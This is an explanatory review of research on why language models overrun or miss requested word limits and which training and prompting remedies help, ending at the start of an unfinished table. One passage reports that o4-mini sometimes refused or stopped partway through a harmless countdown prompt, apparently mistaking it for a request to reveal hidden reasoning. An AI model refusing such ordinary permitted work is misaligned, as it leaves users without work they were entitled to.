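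A better experiment would change the count by the same amount in the untuned and tuned versions of a model. Researchers could alter the whole second-layer output so that it matches the average for a token ten places later, as Gurnee and colleagues did with characters, and measure how much the stopping probability changes. If it changes in the tuned model but barely changes in the untuned one, fine-tuning has connected the count to stopping. If it changes equally in both, the difference in the scaling experiment came from where the information was.

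### Is unused information a representation?

The term "cognition-action gap" implies that a model represents its length but fails to act on it. Whether this is accurate depends partly on what counts as a representation, which philosophers disagree about.

On one long-standing view, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that such theories explain why probes are relevant to representation. On this view, the untuned Llama-3-8B represents its position in the text whether or not it uses that information, and the gap lies between that representation and the decision to stop.

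Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a pattern of hidden states represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. To test for use, a researcher ablates the information by reducing it in every form that the later layers could plausibly read, leaves all other information unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse at the task.

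If a model missed its word limits by just as much after this procedure, its running count would carry information about length that the model doesn't use for that task. The count would then not be a representation of length for the task, so it would be wrong to say that the model represents its length but fails to act on it.

Suppose a model has written 260 words and a probe reads 200 from its hidden state. Under Harding's condition about error, the model misrepresents its length only if correcting the 200 to 260 would improve the output, for example by making the model stop. If the correction changed nothing, the hidden state would still contain a wrong number, but the overrun would need another explanation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a similar use condition for beliefs, so a probe reading of 200 would not by itself show that the model believes it has written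 200 words.

One reply is that a model can use information for one task and not for another. A model trained to count the words in a text presumably uses some information about length to answer. Even if the same information is present while the model writes a summary, it may not affect when the summary ends. Harding's criteria allow for this because they are relative to a task. By those criteria, the model would represent length when counting but not when writing to a limit.

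Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this makes representations less useful as explanations. Someone's map of Toronto should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, not just how they make one particular trip. Yetman therefore ties representation to behaviour related to a feature in general. The state must carry information that the system can use, using it must enable reliable behaviour of that kind, and the state must help cause the behaviour. On this account, a model that used its running count to report lengths could represent its length even while overrunning a limit, and "cognition-action gap" would be a fair name for the failure.

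Yetman also denies that a representation has to lead to success. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Similarly, a model could track its length perfectly and still always stop at one and a half times the requested length. However, Yetman offers these conditions as sufficient and takes no stand on whether they are necessary, so they cannot rule out that unused length information is a representation.

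Whether a model represents its progress towards a word limit depends on which behaviour counts as related to length. Information about position presumably helps a model with other things, such as telling neighbouring words from distant ones. If that kind of use is enough, nearly every language model represents how far it has got in a text. A stricter standard requires behaviour that depends on the amount written. Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this standard for the characters in a line, and Llama-2-13B arguably does for the tokens in a short summary. Nobody has yet shown the same for the words in a 200-word response.

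## Why might a model that can count still miss the limit?

Teaching small models to count words hardly changed how well they kept to limits, but the practice helped once training rewarded the right length. At least five explanations fit some of these results. One is about the counting practice, and the other four are about why a model misses a limit. Several of those four could be true of the same model.

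### The counting practice may not have trained the stopping

When a model writes a 300-word summary that should have had 200 words, the counting task that Zhang and colleagues designed makes it more likely to answer "300" when asked for the summary's length. But keeping to the limit depends on the probability the model gave the end-of-sequence token when it reached word 200. The counting loss would be the same whether that probability was 0.3% or 90%, because the loss includes neither the stopping probability nor the original request. Only the length reward depends on where the model stops.

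This explanation predicts both of the study's results, that training on counting alone brought no gain and that making the reward depend on length did. But it assumes that learning to count affected only the counting task. Every task uses the same weights, so each update to the counting answer also shifts the stopping probability a little, and could in principle have improved it.

Models sometimes carry what they learn from one kind of task to another. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, a made-up word by training the word's vector on examples of long answers. When they asked for synonyms, the model gave "extensive" and "lengthy", though nobody had trained it to describe the word. Here, training on a behaviour carried over to describing it. For counting practice to help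 a model keep to a limit, learning would have to carry over in the opposite direction. The transfer in the experiment was probably also easier, since the same vector appeared in the prompts for long answers and for synonyms.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on responses of the right length, compliance got worse. They suggest that long responses dominated the loss and that the models never saw examples of the wrong length. A 300-word response has roughly 400 tokens and only one of them ends it, so most of the loss concerns which words to write. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward depended only on length.

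### Counting looks back, but a limit requires planning ahead

Suppose a 200-word summary has to cover five points. If the model uses 60 words for each of the first three, it reaches word 180 with two points left. A perfect count is little help by then, since the model has to drop the last points, cram them in or overrun. It needed to detect at word 60 that the first point had taken too much space, which requires estimating the length of the others.

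Breaking lines requires looking much less far ahead than keeping to a word limit. The model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has to compare the room left on a line with the length of the next word, while a model with a 200-word limit has to plan for several sentences it hasn't worded yet.

If poor planning is the problem, help with planning should improve compliance even when the model counts no better. Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, and their ranking, which blames counting most and planning least, goes against this explanation. How convincing the ranking is depends on how they measured each ability in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B:

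- **Identifying:** the model numbers every word of a given text, and the researchers compare its last number with the true count. They subtract the error that remains when every word is just the letter "A".
- **Counting:** the model writes a running total only every few words. Any error beyond the identifying error belongs to counting.
- **Planning:** the model writes a plan that gives each part a number of words, and the researchers compare the plan's total with the target.
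- **Aligning:** the researchers compare the model's own running total at the end of its response with the target.

The plans added up almost exactly, with an error of 0.33 for GPT-4o mini and at most 0.06 for the other three models, apparently in percent.

But adding up word counts is easier than judging how many words each point needs. A model could allot 40 words to each of five points when the first one needs 70. Yuan and colleagues also had another model grade the plans, which scored around 4 out of 5. The grading instructions cover truthfulness, coherence and adherence to the prompt, but not whether each part would fit in its allotted space.

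The same paper has some evidence that planning matters. When the models wrote a plan before the response, the length error fell by 8.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.3 for GPT-4o. It barely changed for Llama-3.1-70B and rose by 2.1 points for GPT-4o mini. The two large drops suggest that Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o had not been planning well in ordinary responses.

Another result suggests that lacking a count of the words remaining is not the main reason models miss the limit. Using Llama-3.1-8B and news summaries, researchers compared several kinds of length marker inserted into the text. The average error was 15.7% when the markers gave the number of words so far, and 27.9% when they gave the number remaining. I would not put much weight on this result, because it covers one model on one task, and models may have seen fewer countdowns in their training text.

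The aligning error measures how far from the target a model stops by its own count, so it is a small cognition-action gap. It was especially large for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-32B when they had to write a count every few words. After looking at individual cases, Yuan and colleagues concluded that the frequent counting disrupted the text and made the models stop early. Something other than the count evidently influenced when these models stopped.

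### Stopping habits may outweigh the count

A model could also compare its count with the limit but give the result too little weight. Suppose the log-odds of stopping at the end of a sentence rise by 0.01 for every word past the limit, and by 6 when the content is complete. At 260 words, 60 over the limit, the extra words multiply the odds of stopping by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Completing the content multiplies them by e^6, or about 400. This model uses its count, but a more accurate one would make almost no difference because the model will nearly always write until it has covered everything.

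If habit dominates, responses should drift toward the length the model would have written without a limit, running over short limits and falling short of long ones. Most models in the *LIFEBench* self-report experiment showed this pattern.

Post-training can change the habitual length a great deal. One common form of reinforcement learning scores responses with a reward model, which researchers train to predict the responses that people prefer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Alibaba models this way and measured their responses on two sets of chat prompts. They also tried a version that scales the reward down for longer responses. The average lengths in tokens were:

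| Model and test | Before | After reinforcement learning | With the length-scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 765 |

Li and colleagues attribute the growth to reward models that favour long responses. Their fix multiplies each reward by 1 / (1 + 0.33 × length / average length), so a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Models trained with this fix scored at least as well on both tests as the verbose ones.

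The growth is sometimes smaller. When Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the same reward model in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, responses grew by about 11% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger open model. Their token counts include the models' reasoning, so the final answers may have grown by more or less than that.

Weng and colleagues also tested the models on IFBench, a set of instructions that a program can check. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the scores fell from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash. This is probably because the training rewarded general quality and gave too little reward for following such instructions exactly. Longer responses are a less likely cause. Another method made responses about 32% shorter than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and the scores were slightly lower still, at 26.0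 and 39.0.

These studies measured how long responses became, not how they changed when the user asked for a length, so they don't directly show that habit overrides a stated limit. Models can also depart from their habits. In the military planning study, GPT-6 Astra wrote far longer briefs without a limit but never exceeded the cap when given one. Reinforcement learning improved compliance in the LARFT study, where the reward measured it, so whether such training helps or hurts compliance depends on what the reward favours.

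### The instruction may not bring out the ability

A model might be able to write to a given length but fail to when the instruction is worded in the usual way. If so, rewording the instruction should improve compliance without any change to the model's weights.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) asked Gemma 2B, an older small model from Google, for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, using the phrase "Ensure that the response is between". On the test prompts, the model's responses never fell within the requested range. The researchers then replaced "Ensure" with a neologism, a new word whose meaning the model had to learn.

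A token enters a model as an embedding, a vector of numbers. The researchers started the new word's embedding as a copy of the one for "Ensure" and trained it on 700 instructions, each paired with a preferred response within the right length range and one outside it. They got the preferred responses by repeatedly telling Gemini 1.5 Pro how many words to add or cut. They froze all of Gemma's other weights, so the model behaved exactly as before when the new word was absent. With the new word, many more responses to unseen prompts fell within the ranges.

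The frozen weights could already produce texts of the right length, and one different vector in the prompt was enough to make them do so. This is strong evidence that a model's response to an ordinary instruction can understate what it is able to do, but much weaker evidence that Gemma could count. Because the two ranges share an endpoint, a word that simply meant "write about 600 words" could satisfy both without the model using the numbers. Both ranges also appeared in training. The paper reports that the responses did target the requested range, but a range that the word had never been trained on, such as 100–200 words, would be a better test.

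The new word may also have worked by overcoming a habit of stopping early. Gemma's ordinary tiramisu recipe fell 344 words short of the 600–1,000 range. The version with the new word reached the range partly by adding a troubleshooting list and a conclusion. This suggests that the word made the model less likely to stop, rather than giving it access to a count.

The follow-up with Gemma-3-4B tested "long" and "short" answers without any number. The model normally wrote about 780 words. A new word for short answers reduced this to about 55, below the 90-word average of its training examples. The new word for long answers raised it only to about 1,040, which is 36% of the way from the normal length to its examples' average of 1,512. A new word therefore cannot always bring out the full behaviour.

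English descriptions of the new words worked about as well as the words themselves. Hewitt and colleagues asked the model to describe each new word, then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions covered 110% of the distance for short answers and 39% for long ones. Single synonyms did much worse. The best one covered 24% of the distance for long answers, and the model's top suggestion had no effect.

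Exact limits are sensitive to wording too. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. For each of 100 questions, they kept the target the same and changed only the phrasing. These are the average success rates of 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Instruction | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
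| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The wording of an instruction can affect whether models meet a length limit, even when people find its meaning clear. In a comparison of nine models, they succeeded 54.9% of the time with the plain instruction but only 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". That wording contains no negative, and "do not fail" did no harm, so negative phrasing does not fully explain the failures. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet the models' success rate was 12 points lower with it than with the plain instruction.

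The models' ability to count cannot have changed between these prompts, so at least part of the failure must come from how they respond to the instruction. But even with good wording, half the answers missed the limit, at lengths that most models can count exactly when the items are identical. Some of those answers may have missed only because the checker also counted headings and any introductory phrase.

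### The internal count may be too coarse

The last and simplest possibility is that the model keeps a count, compares it with the limit and gives it proper weight, but the count is imprecise. The model might not distinguish 190 words from 210, just as a person can see that a crowd has about 200 people without knowing the exact number.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts imprecisely. Ten internal features track the count, and each responds to a range of values, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each count from 1 to 150, the probes' combined estimate had a typical error of 5 characters, about the length of an English word.

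Yet by the third line of a text, the model predicts line breaks with high probability at every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters. Several attention heads each respond to a different gap between the count and the line width, and together they estimate the remaining room precisely. So a model can behave precisely even when one of its components is imprecise, at least over short distances that it has had a lot of practice with.

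For longer responses, Merzouk and colleagues could predict the remaining length of answers to school mathematics problems to within about 37 tokens, or perhaps 28 words. An error of that size would be serious for a 200-word limit. But it includes uncertainty about unwritten text, so it overstates how imprecise the model's running count is. The prediction may also be more accurate for larger models. The error was 38% of that from a constant guess for Qwen3-32B, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-8B.

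If a coarse count is the main problem, a range should be much easier to hit than an exact target, and it is. Zhan and colleagues found that 89% of answers from a subset of six models met a plain request for 8 to 12 words, while answers from the larger group of models missed exact targets of similar size about half the time. An accurate count from outside should also help, and it did for Qwen2.5-32B. The model missed its targets by 4% to 5% when Yuan and colleagues' software inserted true word counts into its text, and by 16% to 35% when it had to write the counts itself.

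With no counts in the text, however, the same model missed by only 8.7%. That figure understates its typical error, because the researchers generated several responses and kept the closest. Still, it suggests that the model followed its own wrong counts when it had to write them down, and did better when it relied on whatever it normally uses.

When Xiao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its true word count after each sentence, it still missed the target by 16 words on average. Stopping only at the ends of sentences cannot explain all of that error. If sentences have about 20 words and the model stopped at the sentence ending nearest the target, it would miss by about 5 words on average.

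A noisy count doesn't fit well with errors that always go in the same direction. In the military planning study, all 30 briefs from Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the 3,000-word cap. If noise made each brief equally likely to land above or below the cap, the chance of that would be about one in a billion. A count that was also biased could explain this, but the model would have to count the average brief, which was 5,239 words long, as 3,000 words or fewer. A strong tendency to write long briefs seems more likely.

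### Which explanations fit together?

Counting practice may have failed to help because it never trained the models to stop. This explanation is compatible with all the others, but it doesn't explain why the models missed limits before the practice. I suspect it is largely right about the LARFT experiment, and that habit and wording cause many of the large, one-sided misses in ordinary use. A coarse count probably matters more for exact targets, once a model is already trying to meet them.

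Some of the explanations also depend on each other. A model with an imprecise count will be less able to detect that one point has used up the space for the next. The effects of habit and wording are especially hard to separate, because a better instruction may work by outweighing the habit.

To separate the explanations, researchers could use the same kind of experiment that would show what fine-tuning changed: alter a model's running count while it writes, and measure the effect on stopping. At word 150 of a 200-word response, for example, they could change the count to 200. They could repeat this earlier in the text, with different wording, and in a model trained only to count. The explanations predict different results:

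| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Counting practice did not train the stopping | The model trained to count has a more accurate count than the original, but its stopping responds no more strongly to a change |
| Poor planning | A change near the limit affects stopping, but a change at word 50 does not make the later points shorter |
| Habit outweighs the count | Stopping becomes slightly more likely, but complete content has a far larger effect |
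| The wording does not bring out the ability | The same change has little effect with the usual instruction and a large one with a better instruction |
| The count is too coarse | Stopping responds strongly, and replacing the model's count with the true one removes most of the error |

To change a model's count of words in ordinary prose, researchers would first have to find an equivalent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count. They would also have to check that changing it does not alter what the model represents about the content.

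## What makes models keep to a limit?

Two kinds of remedy have worked. One trains the model on the lengths of its own responses, which should help if the problem lies in how it has learned to stop. The other inserts a correct count into the text as the model writes, which should help if the model has no usable count of its own. Both can greatly improve compliance, and the cases where they fail also help to show where the gap between representing a limit and keeping to it arises.

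### Rewarding the right length

The length reward in the LARFT study is

max(0, 1 − |actual − requested| / requested).

Zhang and colleagues train on this reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt. The model writes four responses. Each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. For a 200-word request, a group might look like this:

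| Actual length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 0.75 | +0.38 |
| 190 words | 0.95 | +0.93 |
| 250 words | 0.75 | +0.38 |
| 400 words | 0 | −1.69 |

Training still reinforces the two responses that miss by 25%, because the 400-word response pulled the mean down to 0.61. This problem partly corrects itself. Once the model rarely writes 400-word responses, a 250-word response is compared with better ones. In a group with responses of 180, 190 and 205 words, its advantage would be about −1.65.

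The floor at zero causes a different problem. If the model answers a 16-word request with 40, 50, 60 and 80 words, all four responses get zero reward, so training cannot favor the 40-word response over the 80-word one. Responses that are too short get different rewards if their lengths differ, since only an empty one gets zero.

The reward does not measure quality, so by itself it would give 200 words of padding a full score. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues discard responses that repeat themselves excessively and use a small penalty to discourage the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

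A length reward can also change how much a model usually writes without teaching it to follow a length instruction. *How2Everything* (2026) describes models trained to write how-to guides, with an extra reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 97 tokens with that reward and 149 without it, although the user set no limit. In the LARFT study, the requests ranged from 10 to 4,000 words, so learning one new typical length would not have been enough. Learning a typical length for each rough size of request might have brought answers much closer to the requested lengths.

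### Adding the counting task

LARFT combines this reinforcement learning with practice at counting. After each batch of responses, the model learns from their rewards and also learns to state their word counts. The total loss at step t of T is

reinforcement learning loss + λ(t) × awareness loss, where λ(t) = 0.005 × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

The weight λ starts at 0.01, falls to half that midway through training, and reaches zero at the end. These are the *LIFEBench* Length Scores for exact limits under 4,000 words:

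| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

LARFT scored highest on all four models. The reward alone produced between 40% and 80% of the total gain, so most of the improvement usually came from training on the behaviour itself. Plain reinforcement learning beat LARFT in one length comparison, on a benchmark of short texts. Llama-3.1-8B missed the target length there by an average of 6.57 words with plain reinforcement learning and 6.98 with LARFT, but the difference may well be noise.

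How the counting weight shrinks during training seems to matter a lot. When Zhang and colleagues kept it constant, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.4, only 2.5 points more than with reinforcement learning alone. A version whose weight started at 0.05 and shrank to zero scored 79.3, even though its average weight was higher (0.025, against presumably 0.01). Counting late in training, rather than too much counting overall, therefore seems to be harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that a model's sense of length decays unless it keeps practising, though each of these scores appears to come from a single run.

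Counting might also help by keeping the model's responses varied, which has little to do with knowing lengths. Under plain reinforcement learning, the model's next-token probabilities quickly became concentrated on a few options, while under LARFT they stayed more spread out. If all four responses to a prompt have about the same length, comparing them teaches the model little, so more variety could improve training. Replacing the counting task with an unrelated one of similar difficulty would test this.

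As a side effect, LARFT lowered scores on four general tests by a small average of 1.45 points, but the effect varied across models. The paper's text gives the largest drop on tests of knowledge and reasoning as 2.02 points, but its results table shows Llama-3.1-8B falling from 82.5 to 74.5 on GSM8K. The reported average is correct only if it includes that eight-point fall. Plain reinforcement learning lowered Llama's GSM8K score by a similar amount. It also reduced the model's score on a test of general instruction-following from 85.9 to 73.4, while LARFT reduced it to 81.4. When another model judged the quality of long responses, LARFT raised the score for three of the four models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it for three.

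Training takes a lot of computation once but adds none to each response. The paper estimates that the counting task increases the computation for a training step by about a fifth.

### Why copying correct examples made compliance worse

Supervised fine-tuning lowered every Length Score in the table, even though every training example had exactly the length its prompt requested. Scores fell mostly because of short texts. On the short-text benchmark, the models' average error rose from 12–29 words to 45–54 words. On the long texts of LongBench-Write, the fine-tuned models scored 3 to 16 points higher than the originals.

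The training data support the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that long responses dominated the loss. Responses of more than 500 words made up 36% of the examples but contained about 80% of the words, estimated from the midpoint of each length band. A model that learned equally from each token would have learned mainly how to write at length.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned only on examples with the right length, and compliance improved, so the lack of examples with the wrong length cannot be the full explanation. They let each model answer ordinary questions, measured the answers, and rewrote each request to ask for roughly the length the model had produced. After this training, Qwen3-8B's average error on new questions fell from 46 words to 28, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 40 to 29.

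This is the direct form of relabelling that Zhang and colleagues rejected. It may have worked because the models were copying their own writing. They had no new style to learn, so more of what they learned could be about length. In the LARFT study, by contrast, the small models had to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Xiao and colleagues also tested on the same kind of question they trained on, which made success easier. Even so, Qwen3-8B got slightly worse at keeping to limits given in sentences.

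Training a model on bad examples as well as good ones doesn't guarantee that it will keep to a length limit. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters exceeded the requested word range in 744 of 800 descriptions before any training on the task. Many descriptions were still too long after supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse descriptions. Of the 426 pairs, 71 had a rejected description that was too short and 71 had one that was too long. Across all the pairs, the preferred description was on average 0.056 words longer than the rejected one, so the training gave the model almost no overall push towards shorter text. The tests also used different word ranges from those in training.

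### Writing a countdown into the text

A model can avoid keeping an internal count if it writes the count down. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* describes a prompt that makes the model put a number before every word, counting down to zero. A five-word response would be "5 Rain 4 fell 3 on 2 the 1 town 0", and software then deletes the numbers. At each step the model only has to reduce the last number by one and write another word, stopping when it reaches zero.

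For GPT-4.1, the share of responses with exactly the requested length rose sharply:

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 1 to 1,000 words | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| News summaries, 50 words | 18.1% | 85.8% |
| News summaries, 120 words | 9.8% | 81.5% |
| Varied instructions (MT-Bench-LI) | 9.7% | 74.9% |
| *LIFEBench*, 16 to 8,192 words | 4.5% | 39.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a rise from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, but its results table has the more modest figures above. They are still a large improvement for a change of prompt. With the count in its context, GPT-4.1 stops in the right place most of the time, which fits the idea that it usually misses an exact limit because it has no precise count to act on.

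However, a model that usually hits the limit exactly can still fail badly. When Qwen3-8B wrote 50-word news summaries, the countdown raised its exact hits from 5% to 91%, but its average error also rose, from 7 words to 111. The 9% of summaries that missed must have been off by about 1,200 words on average. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers, apparently because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

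The countdown also depends on units that the model can pick out in the text. When *Length Value Model* adapted it to token limits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.8, slightly worse than its 30.9 with an ordinary prompt. A model can easily put a number before each word, but it can't clearly identify where its tokens begin and end.

The countdown lowers quality in some tasks. On MT-Bench-LI, it reduced GPT-4.1's judged quality from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same response, quality rose to 5.33 and 66.9% of responses still had exactly the right length. Composing sentences one numbered word at a time therefore seems to interfere with deciding what to say, which a draft settles beforehand. The exact limit itself probably did not lower quality.

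The number markers also make responses much longer. If each word's marker takes three tokens, a 200-word response grows from about 270 tokens to about 870.

### Using a counter outside the model

Xiao and colleagues leave the counting to software, which pauses the model after each sentence to insert the true length. These are the results for summaries of government reports with targets in tokens:

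| Model and help | Average error | Within 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no help | 52 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, counter | 23 | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, counter and one worked example | 17 | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, no help | 58 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, counter | 61 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, counter and one worked example | 26 | 34% |

The counter alone did not reduce Qwen3-4B's average error, but adding one worked example cut the error by more than half. The same example without the counter helped neither model. Qwen3-4B evidently needed both the count and an example of how to use it.

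A correct count can also make a model focus too much on length. On general questions, the counter lowered Qwen3-8B's quality score from 7.8 to 6.8 and left its average error at about 60 tokens. Xiao and colleagues observe that the model sometimes reached the target length but neglected the answer. Fine-tuning on answers with the counts already inserted raised quality to 8.0 and cut the error to 16 tokens. It also needed at most a quarter as much training as fine-tuning without the counter to reach similar control over length.

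Counting takes almost no computation. The pauses are a bigger problem, because companies usually save money by generating many users' responses together, and pausing one interrupts the batch.

### Telling the model how far off it is

Even a model with an accurate count has to work out how much more to write. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed that step too in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by telling 19 models exactly how many words to add to or cut from a finished draft. Each model could make up to eight revisions, and a draft passed only if it had exactly the right length and kept certain required words or phrases.

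GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.6% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3-32B, 9.6% for Qwen3-8B and 1.5% for Qwen3-1.7B. The weaker models' failures are an unusually clear example of the cognition-action gap, because the prompt gave them the requested length, the actual length and the difference between the two.

Differences in model size and first-draft quality don't explain why some models keep to a limit better than others. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 79.4% of the time, far more often than the larger Qwen3-32B. When Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of small models the same drafts, Llama's success rate was still 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the other model's. Yet Llama-3.1-8B counts poorly, so acting on a stated error is a separate skill from measuring one.

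One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged when asked to do anything from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3-32B could cut too much when shortening a text and add too little when lengthening one. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

Post-training seems to affect how well models keep to a length limit. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B barely responded to some requests to cut words, and post-training largely removed that problem. In Qwen3-8B, post-training led to fewer edits that made the error larger, but it increased the share of edits that left the length unchanged.

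Claude Opus 5 can nearly always correct a text to the exact word when told its error, so an inability to shorten text probably doesn't explain why it usually exceeded the cap in the military planning study. It may have estimated its length too poorly or given the cap too little weight.

When an exact length matters, engineers can let ordinary software decide whether a text meets the limit. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proposes a system in which the model only writes and edits, while the software measures the text and accepts or rejects it. Such a system still needs a model that responds to corrections.

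### Drafting, counting and revising

Reasoning models can produce their own feedback, as Zhang and colleagues found when Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted and revised its drafts. A model that works this way can write without a running count, but it must be able to count a finished draft and then edit it, and models vary greatly in both skills.

Reasoning seems to make models hit the exact length more often without reliably reducing their average error. In the countdown study's free-text task, with an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-R1 hit the exact length 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning V3 model. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its exact hits from 0.6% to 5.6%, but also raised its average deviation from 49% to 68%.

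*Length Value Model* found something similar in newer models, with limits of 32 to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning raised the Length Score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.5 to 53.2 and that of GPT-5.4 from 37.4 to 47.8. But Claude's average deviation also rose, from 66% to 87%. Some of that increase may come from the measurement, because the study took some lengths from the token counts that providers report, which can include the reasoning itself.

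Drafting and counting become impractical for long texts. An 8,192-word draft with a number beside each word would take more than 30,000 tokens before the model revised anything, which may be why the strategy failed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that length. It is less clear why the strategy only partly helped with 16-word limits, where a full count takes few tokens.

Other models can be prompted to follow the same routine. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) told six models to number every word of a draft and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. The models summarised one company's letter to shareholders at lengths from 20 to 5,000 words. Numbering reduced the average length error for four of the six models compared with a plain request. The clearest reduction was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 14.1% to 8.8%. Llama-3.1-70B had little room to improve because its error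 was already below 4%.

The researchers also tried a planning prompt for stories, and five of the six models did worse with it than with a plain request. They conclude that the method suits summaries better than creative writing. But the story prompt asked for an outline and proportionate plot development and left out the numbered words, so the result may have more to do with planning without a count than with stories.

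### What the remedies cost on the same model

Most of these studies use different models and tasks, which makes their gains hard to compare. *Length Value Model* tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B with exact limits in tokens:

| Method | Generation passes | Length Score | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Countdown | 1 | 28.8 | 141% |
| Best of eight responses | 8 | 58.1 | 29% |
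| External counter | 8 | 66.6 | 16% |
| Revision after exact feedback | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
| Length forecaster | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
| Revision with the forecaster | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

Picking the response closest to the length limit from eight ordinary responses nearly doubled the score, without giving the model any new information. The external counter needed frequent updates. With two passes, and so only one count partway through, this method scored 30.4, no better than an ordinary prompt.

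The forecaster is a separate, smaller model that guides the choice of each token. It learns to predict −(1 − 0.997ⁿ), where n is the number of tokens left to write. This value is about −0.26 for 100 tokens and −0.45 for 200. At each step, the software takes the 15 tokens that Qwen2.5-7B ranks as most likely, uses the forecaster to estimate how much text would follow each one, and picks the token whose estimate best matches the length still allowed.

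This worked even with a choice of only two tokens. The score was 29.3 when the software could use only the most likely token and 56.5 when it could choose between the top two. Qwen2.5-7B's second most likely token therefore often led to a better length, but the model lacked a way to choose it. This supports the idea that models miss limits partly because they don't steer the content toward an ending in time. Using the forecaster made generation take 1.9 times as long, even when the software skipped the steps where the next token was nearly certain.

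Making the model more likely to stop takes less computation, but it can cut off needed content. On a set of competition mathematics problems, raising the score of the end-of-sequence token gave 28.6% correct answers at an average of 307 tokens, while gently favouring tokens with shorter length forecasts gave 45.6% at almost the same length. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, got better results by adjusting the end-of-sequence token's score according to the model's uncertainty and the length so far, and by checking that the response was structurally complete. Their shortened responses scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, against 8.42 for the originals and 6.46 for responses cut off at matching lengths.

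## Does the same gap appear in tasks other than length control?

Researchers have reported similar gaps in at least five other tasks: a gambling game in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), games against an opponent in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), a small maze in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the choice of tools in *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026). In each, a model seems to have the information it needs but does not act on it.

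A reported gap is easiest to interpret when knowing and doing share a scale:

| Study | Measure of knowing | Measure of doing | One scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
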